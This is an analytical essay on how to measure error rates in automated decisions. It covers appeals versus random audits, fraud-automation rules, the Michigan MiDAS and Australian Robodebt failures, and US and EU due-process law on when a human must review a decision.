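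Platforms have to publish error rates for their automated moderation, but appeals can't supply those rates, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. TikTok reports that 97.6% of its automated decisions were right. That figure comes from later checks, according to the trade publication Global Dating Insights. Whichever count of its decisions is used, TikTok reversed a larger share on appeal than the 2.4% that the checks found wrong. The two figures may be compatible, because users can also complain about human decisions and about posts that TikTok left up. Later checks measure the error rate only if TikTok picks the decisions at random and the checkers judge them correctly.

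YouTube reversed its decision in only 9.6% of complaints, a far smaller share than TikTok. Yet it reports that 86.4% of its automated decisions on users' content and 96.3% of those on adverts were right, both below TikTok's 97.6%. If the platforms measure errors in the same way, YouTube has a higher error rate despite reversing far fewer of the decisions users complain about. Its reversal rate may be lower because it receives more weak complaints. In six months it issued 1.5 million suspensions for complaints that it considered clearly unfounded, almost all of the suspensions of this kind that Maynard counted.

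### Out-of-court rulings without the evidence

In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases. The Commission did not publish how many of these reversals were default rulings, in which the user wins because the platform never sent the disputed content.

Such rulings can dominate the totals. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* gives the breakdown for one of these bodies:

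| Ruling | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default in the user's favour | 7,378 | 72% |
| Overturned after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of cases when defaults are included, and 59% of those in which the Centre saw the content. Maynard counts 7,770 rulings across all such bodies in the second half of 2025, of which platforms lost 85.5%. That figure probably includes many defaults, since it is so close to the Centre's 88%, but the data don't separate them.

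The problem is clearest in disputes over suspended accounts. The Centre accepted more than 5,000 of them but received the content for fewer than 150, and it sided with the user in only 35% of those. A default win may not help the user much. The Centre's rulings took 65 days on average and don't bind platforms, which don't consistently report whether they follow them. A wrong suspension can therefore remain in place even after the user wins the dispute.

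### Selective labels

An organisation usually learns the correct answer only for some cases, and its own decisions influence which ones. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because in machine learning the correct answer for a case is its label. For example, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment will probably hear from the cardholder, but a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was genuine.

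The two designs produce human judgments on different sets of cases. In the 10,000-case example, the machine's error rate is 5%. Under after-the-fact correction, the agency receives 200 appeals and reverses 160 (80%). Under selective prior review, officials read the 1,000 uncertain files and disagree with the machine on 360 (36%), partly because of their own mistakes. Using either figure as the error rate for all decisions would badly overestimate it.

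The agency could make the opposite mistake and underestimate the error rate by counting only the errors it has confirmed. The 160 reversals are 1.6% of all decisions, less than a third of the true error rate. Combining the designs provides more labels but still misses some errors. The machine makes 200 errors in the 9,000 cases it decides with confidence. The people affected appeal 80 of them, and no official reviews the other 120.

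### How many files to audit

A random audit closes this gap because every decision has a known chance of selection, whether or not anyone complained. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{m^2}$$

files. For an error rate of about 5% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives

$$n = \frac{3.84 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}825.$$

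The number of files to audit barely depends on the size of the caseload once the caseload is large. For the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials, 1,825 files would be about one in 2,250. An agency with 10,000 cases would need slightly fewer, about 1,540. At 5 units a file, they would cost 7,700, a fifth of the total cost of after-the-fact correction in the example. Random audits are much more affordable for large organisations. A smaller one could accept a wider margin of error, since doubling the margin cuts the sample to about a quarter.

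An audit of 385 unappealed Medicare Advantage denials would estimate the share that are wrong to within 5 percentage points, even if that share were half, where the estimate is least precise. The error rate among all denials would then be known to within about 4.4 points, instead of lying somewhere between 9.3% and 98%.

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group, such as self-employed applicants whose claims a model misjudges with high confidence. An agency that wants a margin of error of one percentage point for each of ten groups needs to sample about 1,825 files from each. It can also audit some groups more heavily, as long as it corrects for this when calculating the overall rate.

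Auditors' own mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose the true error rate is 5% and auditors judge 95% of both correct and incorrect decisions accurately. They would find 95% of the errors, which is 4.75% of all files, and wrongly object to 5% of the correct decisions, which is another 4.75%. The measured error rate would be 9.5%, and a larger sample would not bring it closer to 5%. The agency can correct for this if it knows how accurate its auditors are. It can also have several people judge each file independently, as the researchers did with the default judgments in Los Angeles.

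An audit also depends on what is in the file. An auditor could find the back pay on the rent claimant's payslip, but not a letter from her employer that she never sent. Appeals bring in such missing facts, so the two methods can find different errors. An audit that estimates a 5% error rate doesn't identify the wrong decisions outside the sample, so the people affected still need an appeal or a wider search of the files.

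### When the answers arrive late

An audit measures past decisions, and the error rate may have changed since, for example because applicants have learned where the threshold is. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, calculates how much automation an organisation can justify when its evidence is incomplete and out of date. A model gives each payment a fraud score. Software may approve low scores and block high ones, and analysts decide the rest. The organisation also audits a random share of the automatic decisions, but the correct answers arrive only after a delay. It may automate a range of scores only if

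$$U + L \times \text{age} \le \alpha.$$

Here α is the highest error rate the organisation accepts, and U is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate in the audited cases. L is the largest rise in the error rate per period that the organisation wants to allow for, and age is the average age of the evidence, in periods.

In one example, the simulated audits of 6,643 low-scoring online payments found 85 errors, or 1.3%. U was 1.906%, which is 0.094 percentage points below the 2% limit. The evidence was 15.2 days old on average, so the software could approve all payments in this range only if the organisation assumed that the error rate was rising by no more than about 0.006 points a day.

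Delay alone reduced automation sharply. On Elliptic++, a set of Bitcoin transactions, with 20% of cases audited, the share of cases that the rule allowed the software to decide fell from 75.3% with no delay to 42.4% with a delay of seven periods. On card payments from the ULB-Worldline data, with 10% audited, there was enough evidence to automate 25.4% of the time with no delay and 2.9% with a delay of seven hours.

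Automation fell further when Deng assumed that the error rate might be rising. The table shows the share of cases that the software could decide for each assumed rise per period. The rise is given as a share of the error limit. The delay was three periods for the first three datasets and one month for the fourth, BAF, a set of synthetic bank account applications.

| Dataset | No rise | Rise of 1% | Rise of 2.5% | Rise of 10% |
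|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 84.4% | 53.0% | 5.4% | 0% |
| ULB-Worldline (card payments) | 67.4% | 40.5% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Elliptic++ (Bitcoin) | 81.3% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 0% |
| BAF (account applications) | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

A period is a day for the online payments, an hour for the card payments and a month for the account applications, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The falls also reflect an assumption about change, not a measurement of it. Deng proves that some assumption is unavoidable, because two situations can have identical audit results up to today even if today's automatic decisions are all right in one and all wrong in the other.

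Audits also take time from the analysts whom automation was supposed to relieve. On the online payments, with a three-day delay, auditing 5% of cases required analysts to read 27.0% of all payments, including the audits. Auditing 10% lowered this share to 23.2%, because better evidence allowed more automation. Auditing 20% raised it to 29.5%, and auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%.

Deng simulated the audits and the delays on existing datasets and treated the recorded labels as correct, so the study doesn't show how a real fraud team would perform. The rule can also hold back automation that would have been safe. On the card payments, a fixed policy based on older audits automated 88.6% of cases, while Deng's rule with no assumed rise automated 67.4%. Only 0.018% of the payments approved by the fixed policy were fraudulent, well below the limit of 0.1%. Late labels reduce the share of decisions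 that an organisation can show to be safe, though the share that is safe may be larger.

A benefits agency can avoid much of this delay by auditing decisions as they are made. In the rent example, an official could check a refusal in the week the machine issues it, whereas an appeal shows whether the refusal was correct only in week ten, or week nineteen in a complex case. A bank has less choice, because it may not know that a payment was fraudulent until the cardholder disputes it.

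## Case reports of large failures in benefits systems

The Medicare Advantage figures can't show how many unappealed denials were wrong, because nobody rechecked them. Michigan did recheck its fraud findings against unemployed people, after the system that produced them had failed badly. Courts, auditors and commissions rarely examine a system this closely unless something has gone wrong, so their reports can show how a design fails and how bad the results can be, but not how often it fails.

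### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began to use software called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes the procedure in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, an opinion from December 2020:

1. The software compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had reported and flagged any discrepancy.
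2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. If she didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.
4. She then had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency demanded the money back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If she didn't pay, it took her tax refund and then part of her wages.

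Claimants therefore had to prove their innocence, and failing to reply counted as guilt. MiDAS could not assess intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake. The agency also sent many questionnaires to old addresses, or to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, didn't answer hers. A year later the agency billed her for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. She admitted that she had been deleting the agency's emails, as people might well do once they have stopped claiming.

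Many of the discrepancies came from the agency's own arithmetic. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency divided the total evenly over the weeks. For example, a cook might earn $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, lose her job, and truthfully report no earnings for the other eight weeks. The agency would divide her $6,500 by 13 and conclude that she earned $500 every week, so she would appear to have hidden $500 in each of the eight weeks. The method is accurate only for people with the same pay every week, so it misstates the weekly earnings of anyone who loses a job in the middle of a quarter.

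Khadija Cole, another plaintiff, had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks, according to the agency's notice. A figure that is identical to the cent for a whole quarter probably came from such a division. (Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency, so her case doesn't prove that the finding was wrong.)

### What Michigan found when it checked

Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

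| Who made the finding | Findings without an appeal | Share reversed | Number reversed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The often-quoted 93% figure in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the agency had checked only some of the cases.

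The agency counted another 4,955 cases that people had resolved on appeal, so people appealed only about 7% of all findings. Even if all of those appeals concerned wrong findings, only about 10% of wronged people appealed, far below the roughly 34% that correcting errors later needed in the 10,000-case example.

The 70% should be interpreted carefully, because a reversal didn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages if the employer didn't supply weekly figures, which was common, so some people who had committed fraud probably had their findings reversed. But even if half of the reversals were undeserved, at most 18% of wronged people had appealed.

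In the year to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them. A manager who used that figure to estimate how many of the fraud findings were wrong would have guessed far too low, though the comparison isn't direct because the figure covers disputes of every kind.

Claimants had extensive formal rights to challenge decisions, but those who used them could still lose money in the meantime. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* lists five stages, from a request that the agency reconsider to a review in state court. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) concerns Grant Bauserman, who received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and objected on time. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015 while his objection was still open, and cleared him completely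 at the end of September. The wrong decision stood for 301 days, more than nine times the roughly 32 days at which prior review became cheaper in the 10,000-case example.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after the launch, and finished its review two years later. It began refunding more than $20.8 million, an average of roughly $470 per reversed finding. The average is low partly because the agency had collected nothing in many of those cases.

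Compensation took much longer. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the agency blamed computer errors for about 40,000 wrongful accusations. The settlement covered only people who had lost money without a chance to be heard. The claimants' law firm puts the number covered at more than 3,000 in *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, so the average payment was no more than about $6,700 before legal costs.

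Refunds and settlements can't undo all the harm. Three of the five plaintiffs in the federal case filed for bankruptcy and listed debts to the agency. Those debts may not have caused the bankruptcies, but refunds paid years later would not have prevented them.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From July 2015 to November 2019, its government used a scheme now known as Robodebt to reclaim supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It relied heavily on averaging a person's income over a period and comparing the result with what the person had reported at the time. An expert who reported to the later inquiry explains in a summary for Austaxpolicy that this assumed stable earnings throughout the year. For example, a student who works full time in the holidays and claims benefits during term would seem to have earned money while claiming.

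*Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate inquiry report, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, an average of about A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A later government said there were more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

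Recipients again had to disprove the debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that didn't explain how the debt had arisen and, during some periods, gave no phone number. The department told people to upload payslips and bank statements, and the royal commission heard evidence that it refused to review debts without them. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Someone who received a letter in late 2016 about that year needed payslips more than five years old.

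The scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government continued it for almost three more years. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. A federal court also found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt it had calculated wholly or partly by averaging.

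That decision is the closest thing to an admitted error rate, and in a legal sense the rate is 100%. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but averaging couldn't establish whether they had. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, the commissioner called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

### One fault and thousands of errors

In both cases, a single faulty rule made the same mistake in every file with the same features. Statisticians call such errors correlated: if one file is wrong, similar files are probably wrong too. Let n be the number of decisions, p the chance that any one of them is wrong and ρ the correlation between errors in any two of them. The variance of the total number of errors is then

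$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,[\,1+(n-1)\rho\,].$$

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and expects 500 errors. If the errors are independent, the correlation between them, ρ, is zero and the standard deviation is about 22, so the agency will almost always see between 430 and 570 errors. Now suppose instead that there is a one-in-ten chance that a faulty rule produces wrong decisions in half of all cases, or about 5,000, and that otherwise the agency makes no errors. The expected number is still 500, but ρ is about 0.47 and the standard deviation is about 1,500.

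This matters even to an agency that cares only about the average, because the harm from each error depends on how many others there are. An appeals office has a fixed staff. A team that can handle 21 appeals a day could keep up in the earlier example. But with 5,000 errors in ten days and a 40% appeal rate, 200 people appeal each day. After ten days, 1,790 appeals are waiting, and the team needs another 85 days to clear them even if no more arrive.

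Michigan's low appeal rate hid how much work it would take to correct the errors. If everyone with a wrong finding had appealed, the state would have needed to hear about ten times as many cases. The agency's own review began in 2016 and took until August 2017. In Australia, the department hired temporary staff to handle the inquiries that Robodebt caused, but according to Community Legal Centres Australia, these staff lacked the expertise for the job.

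An appeal also corrects only one file. An official who accepts that the cook earned nothing in eight weeks cancels her debt, but the software continues to divide other people's wages by 13. The rule changes only if someone with the authority to change it notices the pattern. In its 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the district court cites testimony by Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, that he advised against the decision trees for fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. The director who eventually switched off the automatic findings did so because staff had told her that the system was finding fraud too often.

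The agency also had less reason to look for the fault while it was collecting the penalties. Its revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million under MiDAS, according to Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. Like the insurer that gains from wrongful refusals, the agency could profit from its errors as long as few people appealed.

One advantage of correlated errors is that a shared fault is easy to detect. Because 85% of the computer-made findings were wrong, a random audit of ten files would have had a 99% chance of including at least six wrong ones. Once someone has found the fault, the agency can also search for every file it affected, as Michigan eventually did. The *Psyche* essay argues for mandatory audits over individual appeals, partly because better-off people are more likely to appeal. MiDAS supports the use of audits, but the auditor would have had to compare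 the findings with weekly wages and the legal definition of fraud. An auditor who only checked whether the software had followed the agency's rules would have passed most of the findings.

### Why a confidence threshold would not have helped

The *Psyche* essay describes MiDAS as a predictive tool, but the district court describes it as using fixed decision trees. The difference matters for selective prior review, because a decision tree that treats a claimant's failure to reply in time as fraud doesn't estimate its own chance of error, so it can't identify uncertain cases.

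Replacing the tree with a statistical model might not have helped either. Suppose the agency had trained a model on its own past findings, which recorded everyone who didn't reply as having committed fraud. The model would have learned this pattern and estimated almost no chance of error in such cases. It would have looked well calibrated, because the agency would have checked its predictions against the same faulty findings. Under Chow's rule, none of these cases would have gone to an official.

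Sending every case to a person would have caught more errors, but how many more would have depended on what that person was allowed to do. The agency reviewed 22,589 findings that involved investigators and reversed 44% of them, compared with 85% of the automated findings. Investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure the value of human review. Staff could also make findings from the same decision trees as the software. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through the review, attributes 72% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement to averaged wages and only 15% to new information from the claimant.

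CSG, a consulting company, had advised the agency to have MiDAS only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the recommendation. CSG also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, and it recommended averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. Reviewers in such a system would have had good reasons to approve the software's recommendations, and they would have seen the same averaged wages the software used.

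To be useful, human review before a decision would have required weekly wage records, and officials with time to request them and permission to drop a case without them. Agencies can require such review for a whole class of decisions, such as every accusation of fraud, however low the estimated chance of error. This is closer to Canada's practice of grading decisions by their stakes than to reviewing only cases where the chance of error exceeds a threshold.

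### Paying quickly in the pandemic

MiDAS and Robodebt both wrongly took money from people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Michigan agency that ran MiDAS wrongly paid money out, and then it went back to wrongly taking money from people.

In April 2020, as unemployment claims arrived in unprecedented numbers, leaders of Michigan's unemployment agency gave the governor's office a presentation on the trade-off between paying quickly and avoiding overpayments (state audit, reported in WKAR's *Auditor General's report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims*, 2021). In a 2020 letter, the Michigan Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity said the agency had also moved fraud investigators to work on payments, and acknowledged that the staffing changes probably made fraud easier.

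Michigan's auditor general estimated improper unemployment payments at $3.9 billion, about a tenth of the $39 billion paid to 3.5 million residents, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion improper unemployment payments, audit says*. The state was unlikely to recover most of the improper payments. A later report by the consulting firm Deloitte estimated fraud at up to $8.5 billion, according to Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*. Improper payments and fraud are different categories, so the second figure isn't simply an update of the first. The same article gives $3.8 billion in erroneous payments for Ohio and cites press reports of more than $20 billion in fraudulent payments in California.

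Paying quickly may still have been the right choice despite these losses. Most of the money presumably went to people who qualified, many of whom had suddenly lost their income, and no one has measured how much a slower system would have harmed them. Deloitte attributed 97% of the fraudulent payments to federal funds, so Michigan had less reason to check claims than if the money had been its own.

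The losses show when provisional payment becomes dangerous. The 9% threshold in the rent example assumed that a day of wrongful payment did only a tenth as much harm as a day of wrongful refusal. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. Organised fraud raises the threshold because agencies rarely recover the money. Fraud also lowers the share of claims that are valid, since easy payments attract more false ones.

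Stricter checks then left many claims unresolved. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news service of the Mackinac Center think tank, cited another state audit in reporting that the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022. The agency had paid nothing in nearly 80% of them, or roughly 640,000. Many of these claims were probably fraudulent and rightly unpaid. But if only 5% were valid, 32,000 people were waiting for money they were owed, some of them possibly since 2020. They had no decision to appeal because the agency had neither approved nor refused their claims.

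The agency ordered other claimants to repay pandemic benefits before it had determined whether they had objected in time, or at all. *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024), a notice from the agency, describes a $55 million fund to compensate them. *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025) reports that the settlement covered more than 23,000 people, with an average award of just over $1,400. A judge has since approved it, according to Legal Reader.

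## How courts, legislators and the public weigh error, cost and delay

Michigan's unemployment agency took Grant Bauserman's tax refund while his objection was still open. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid governments in the United States to take a person's property without "due process of law", so whether they may act first and hear the objection later is a constitutional question. In two decisions in the 1970s, the Supreme Court gave opposite answers for two kinds of benefit.

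### A hearing before the money stops

*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned welfare recipients in New York City, where officials already reviewed each case before stopping payments. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility discussed it with her and then asked a supervisor to approve ending her payments. A supervisor who agreed sent her a letter with the reasons, and she had seven days to request a review by a more senior official, with whom she could communicate only in writing. If that official agreed with the supervisor, payments stopped at once. She could then have a full hearing in person and, if she won, receive everything wrongly withheld.

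The Court found this inadequate. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, held that recipients must be able to present their case orally and question hostile witnesses before the payments stop. His main reason was that ending welfare too early may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone who has to spend her days finding food and shelter is also less able to fight a wrong decision and get it corrected.

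New York argued that most people don't challenge a benefit cut-off, so holding hearings only afterwards saves both benefit payments and staff time. Brennan agreed that earlier hearings would cost more and that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people while they waited for a hearing. He thought the state could limit these costs by holding hearings promptly and using its staff well.

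The hearing that *Goldberg* requires combines the two designs. The recipient has to ask for it, as with an appeal, but the agency keeps paying her until it is over, which amounts to a provisional decision in her favour. The ruling covers only people who already receive welfare, so it would not have helped the woman with the back pay, because the automated system refused her first claim.

### Disability benefits that stop first

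George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 he told the state agency that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him explaining why it planned to end his benefits. He objected in writing, but the benefits stopped that summer. He could have asked the agency to reconsider and then had a hearing before an administrative law judge, with full back payment if he won. Instead, he sued, claiming a right to a hearing before benefits were stopped.

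Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, upheld the agency's procedure for the majority. He named three factors that courts should generally consider:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of any additional safeguard;
3. the government's interest, including the money and work that the safeguard would cost.

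On the first factor, Powell noted that disability benefits aren't based on financial need, and that families who fall below subsistence level can turn to other programmes. On the second, he reasoned that disability decisions mostly depend on medical reports, which doctors can put in writing, whereas welfare decisions often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. Eldridge had also been able to respond to the agency's reasons before it decided. On the third, he expected most recipients to demand a hearing if their payments continued until then. The money paid to ineligible people could then come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

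The delay did not change the result. The government conceded that a decision came 10 to 11 months after the request for a hearing. Recipients had to go through reconsideration first, so more than a year passed between the cut-off and the final decision. Powell acknowledged that their hardship might be significant, but thought it was probably less than a welfare recipient's.

Brennan dissented, joined by Justice Marshall. He cited statements at oral argument that the loss of benefits had led to foreclosure on Eldridge's home and repossession of the furniture, so that he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Back payment can't repair that kind of harm. Powell had relied on the possibility of such harm earlier in the opinion, when he let Eldridge sue without first using up his appeals. But when he weighed the interests, he described Eldridge's only interest as receiving the money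 without interruption.

### The test as a comparison of expected costs

Posner (1982), in *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee*, restates the *Mathews* test as arithmetic. The benefit of a safeguard is the value of what a person could lose, multiplied by the probability of losing it through an error that the safeguard would prevent. A court then compares this benefit with the cost of the safeguard. Let V be the harm from a wrongful loss, p₀ the chance of one without the safeguard, p₁ the chance with it and B the cost per case. The safeguard is worthwhile when

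$$(p_0-p_1)\,V > B.$$

This is Chow's rule with imperfect reviewers. The machine's chance of error is p₀, the reviewer's is p₁, and B is the cost of a review.

Powell included in V only the harm up to the final decision, because a recipient who wins receives retroactive payment. This measure is right for people who appeal and win, if the delay does no permanent damage. In the 10,000-case example, an error cost 20 units if an appeal reversed it, but 76.4 on average. A court that used 20 for every error would reject many safeguards that are worth their cost, especially those, such as selective prior review, that help people who would never appeal.

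B also includes the benefits that the government pays to ineligible people while they wait for a hearing. Suppose a share e of planned terminations is wrong, and a dollar wrongly withheld does k times as much harm as a dollar wrongly paid. As with provisional payment of the rent claim, the agency should keep paying if that does less expected harm, which, leaving aside the cost of the hearings themselves, is the case when

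$$k > \frac{1-e}{e}.$$

The rule is one way to reconcile the two cases. If the error rates were similar, the Court could have required payments to continue for welfare recipients but not for disabled workers because it thought losing a dollar hurts welfare recipients more.

### From 3.3% to 58.6%

The parties in *Mathews* disagreed about how often the agency was wrong, citing reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on which decisions they counted. Taking each rate as the error rate, the last column shows how much worse it must be to withhold a dollar wrongly than to pay one wrongly for continued payment to be the better choice.

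| Reversals as a share of | Rate | k must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsidered decisions that people appealed further | 58.6% | 0.7 |
| All denials | 12.2% | 7.2 |
| All denials, leaving out reversals at reconsideration | 3.3% | 29 |

Payments should continue at the highest rate even if a wrongly paid dollar does slightly more harm than a wrongly withheld one. To justify continuing them at the lowest rate, a wrongly withheld dollar would have to do 29 times as much harm as a wrongly paid one.

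None of the three figures (58.6%, 3.3% and 12.2%) is the error rate. The 58.6% comes from people who appealed after the agency had turned them down twice. If the 3.3% and 58.6% figures cover the same cases, only about 5.6% of people with a denial appealed that far (3.3 divided by 58.6). If payments had continued during an appeal, many more people with weak cases would have appealed and the 58.6% rate would have fallen. Powell's footnote calls the 12.2% the "overall rate of error", but it too counts only reversals.

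The 3.3% figure excludes the roughly three-quarters of reversals that came at reconsideration. Powell excluded them because this stage took a median of only two months, so the loss was much smaller than for people who waited for a hearing. But two months without benefits could still lead to eviction for someone who pays rent monthly.

Powell called these reversal rates relevant but "not controlling", and he relied little on them. Recipients could submit new evidence at any stage, and between 30% and 40% of appealed cases in fiscal year 1973 involved a new medical examination, so a reversal didn't always mean the first decision was an error. His caution was justified, but it left the Court to judge the second factor mostly by how reliable medical reports seemed in general. A random audit of a few hundred terminations could have given the Court a much better estimate of the error rate.

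### Towed cars and parking tickets

*Sutton*, a later case, shows how the test works when less is at stake. Milwaukee had towed illegally parked cars without warning the owners. Posner found that the owners usually lost only a few hours' use of their cars and that the police rarely made mistakes about illegal parking. Advance notice would also have defeated the purpose, since a warned driver would move the car. The court therefore let the city tow first, on the understanding that it would post a notice within 24 hours and offer an informal hearing within one business day.

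The city accepted a duty to warn the owners of abandoned cars. Those owners are not about to drive the cars away, so warning them first does little to hinder towing. The seriousness of an error matters less here than whether the authority can still act after hearing the objection.

Courts have tolerated much longer waits than one day. In *City of Los Angeles v. David*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the *Mathews* factors to the case of a man who got his hearing 27 days after the city towed his car. It found no violation and reversed a lower court that had called for a hearing within five days.

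Posner (1997), in *Van Harken v. City of Chicago*, put numbers into the formula. Drivers wanted the police officer who wrote a parking ticket to attend the hearing so they could question him. Chicago issued 4 million tickets a year, and about 67,000 led to a hearing in person. Posner assumed that the demand for hearings would double, because drivers would hope the officer wouldn't appear, and that officers would attend half of the hearings, at two hours each. This would take 134,000 police hours a year, or 67 full-time officers.

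To estimate the benefit, Posner assumed that an officer's presence would cut the chance of a wrongful fine from 5% to 2.5%. With an average fine of $55, the saving is $55 × 0.025, or about $1.38 per hearing. Over the 67,000 hearings with an officer present, the total is about $92,000, or 69 cents per hour of police time. Posner called his figures inexact, but they could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion.

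He also refused to count the drivers' right to appeal to a court as a safeguard. Filing an appeal cost $200 and the highest possible fine was $100, which made the appeal "an illusory remedy". The city's procedure passed the test even without counting the appeal. By the same reasoning, an agency that relies on correcting errors later should have to show that an appeal is worth making.

### What the test leaves out

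Critics have attacked the *Mathews* test for decades, and *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood!*, by Lawson, Ferguson and Montero, reviews the main objections. One is that a court can weigh factors against each other only if they have a common unit, which the test doesn't provide. The legal scholar Edward Rubin also questioned how useful weighing is for factors like these. The formula above has the same problem, because someone still has to choose k.

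Another objection is that the test values a hearing only for the errors it prevents. Jerry Mashaw argued soon after the decision that people who have no part in decisions about their lives feel alienated and lose some of their dignity, even if the result is correct. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, he criticises the Court for concentrating on technique instead of asking which values due process protects. One could add a term for dignity to the formula, but in *Van Harken* dignity would have to be worth more than an hour or two of police time per hearing to change the result.

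The test's history helps explain its focus on accuracy. Lawson and colleagues trace the three factors to the government's brief. The government's lawyers emphasised accuracy because they were confident they could show that oral hearings would prevent few errors about medical conditions. The trade union federation supporting Eldridge accepted the same three factors in its brief and disputed only how they applied.

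Lawson and colleagues nevertheless defend *Mathews* as a common language in which lawyers can argue about fairness. They think courts went wrong later, when they began to treat it as a procedure for reaching decisions. They seem right about what the test can do. Writing down V, p₀ and B forces each side to say which number it disputes, even if nobody can measure all of them. But a judge still has to decide, and Powell's instruction to give "substantial weight" to officials' good-faith judgement favours the agency when the numbers are missing.

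*Adaptable Due Process* argues that welfare hearings have become less effective since the 1970s because more recipients have jobs they could endanger by attending, legal aid has become scarcer, and agencies cut off benefits through automated decisions that are difficult to challenge. Each of these changes makes errors more likely to persist.

Lukoff (2025), in *Mailing It In*, applies the same reasoning to notices. After examining benefit programmes in three states, he argues that courts weighing the factors today should find mailed letters inadequate on their own and require emails or text messages as well. But Michigan's fraud questionnaires went unread both on paper and online, so an electronic notice isn't sufficient by itself either.

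### When European rules require a person

American courts ask how much procedure a particular decision needs. European legislators have instead written rules for automated decisions as a class, which differ on when a person must become involved.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closest to requiring human review before a decision is made. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Correction afterwards is therefore adequate under these exceptions,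 but a person must take part in any other decision with such effects.

An organisation can't satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR simply by putting an employee at the end of the process. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even when a bank employee formally refuses the loan. This is similar to the worry about reviewers who approve whatever the software recommends, but the court's test is how much the score influences the decision, not how accurate the reviewer is.

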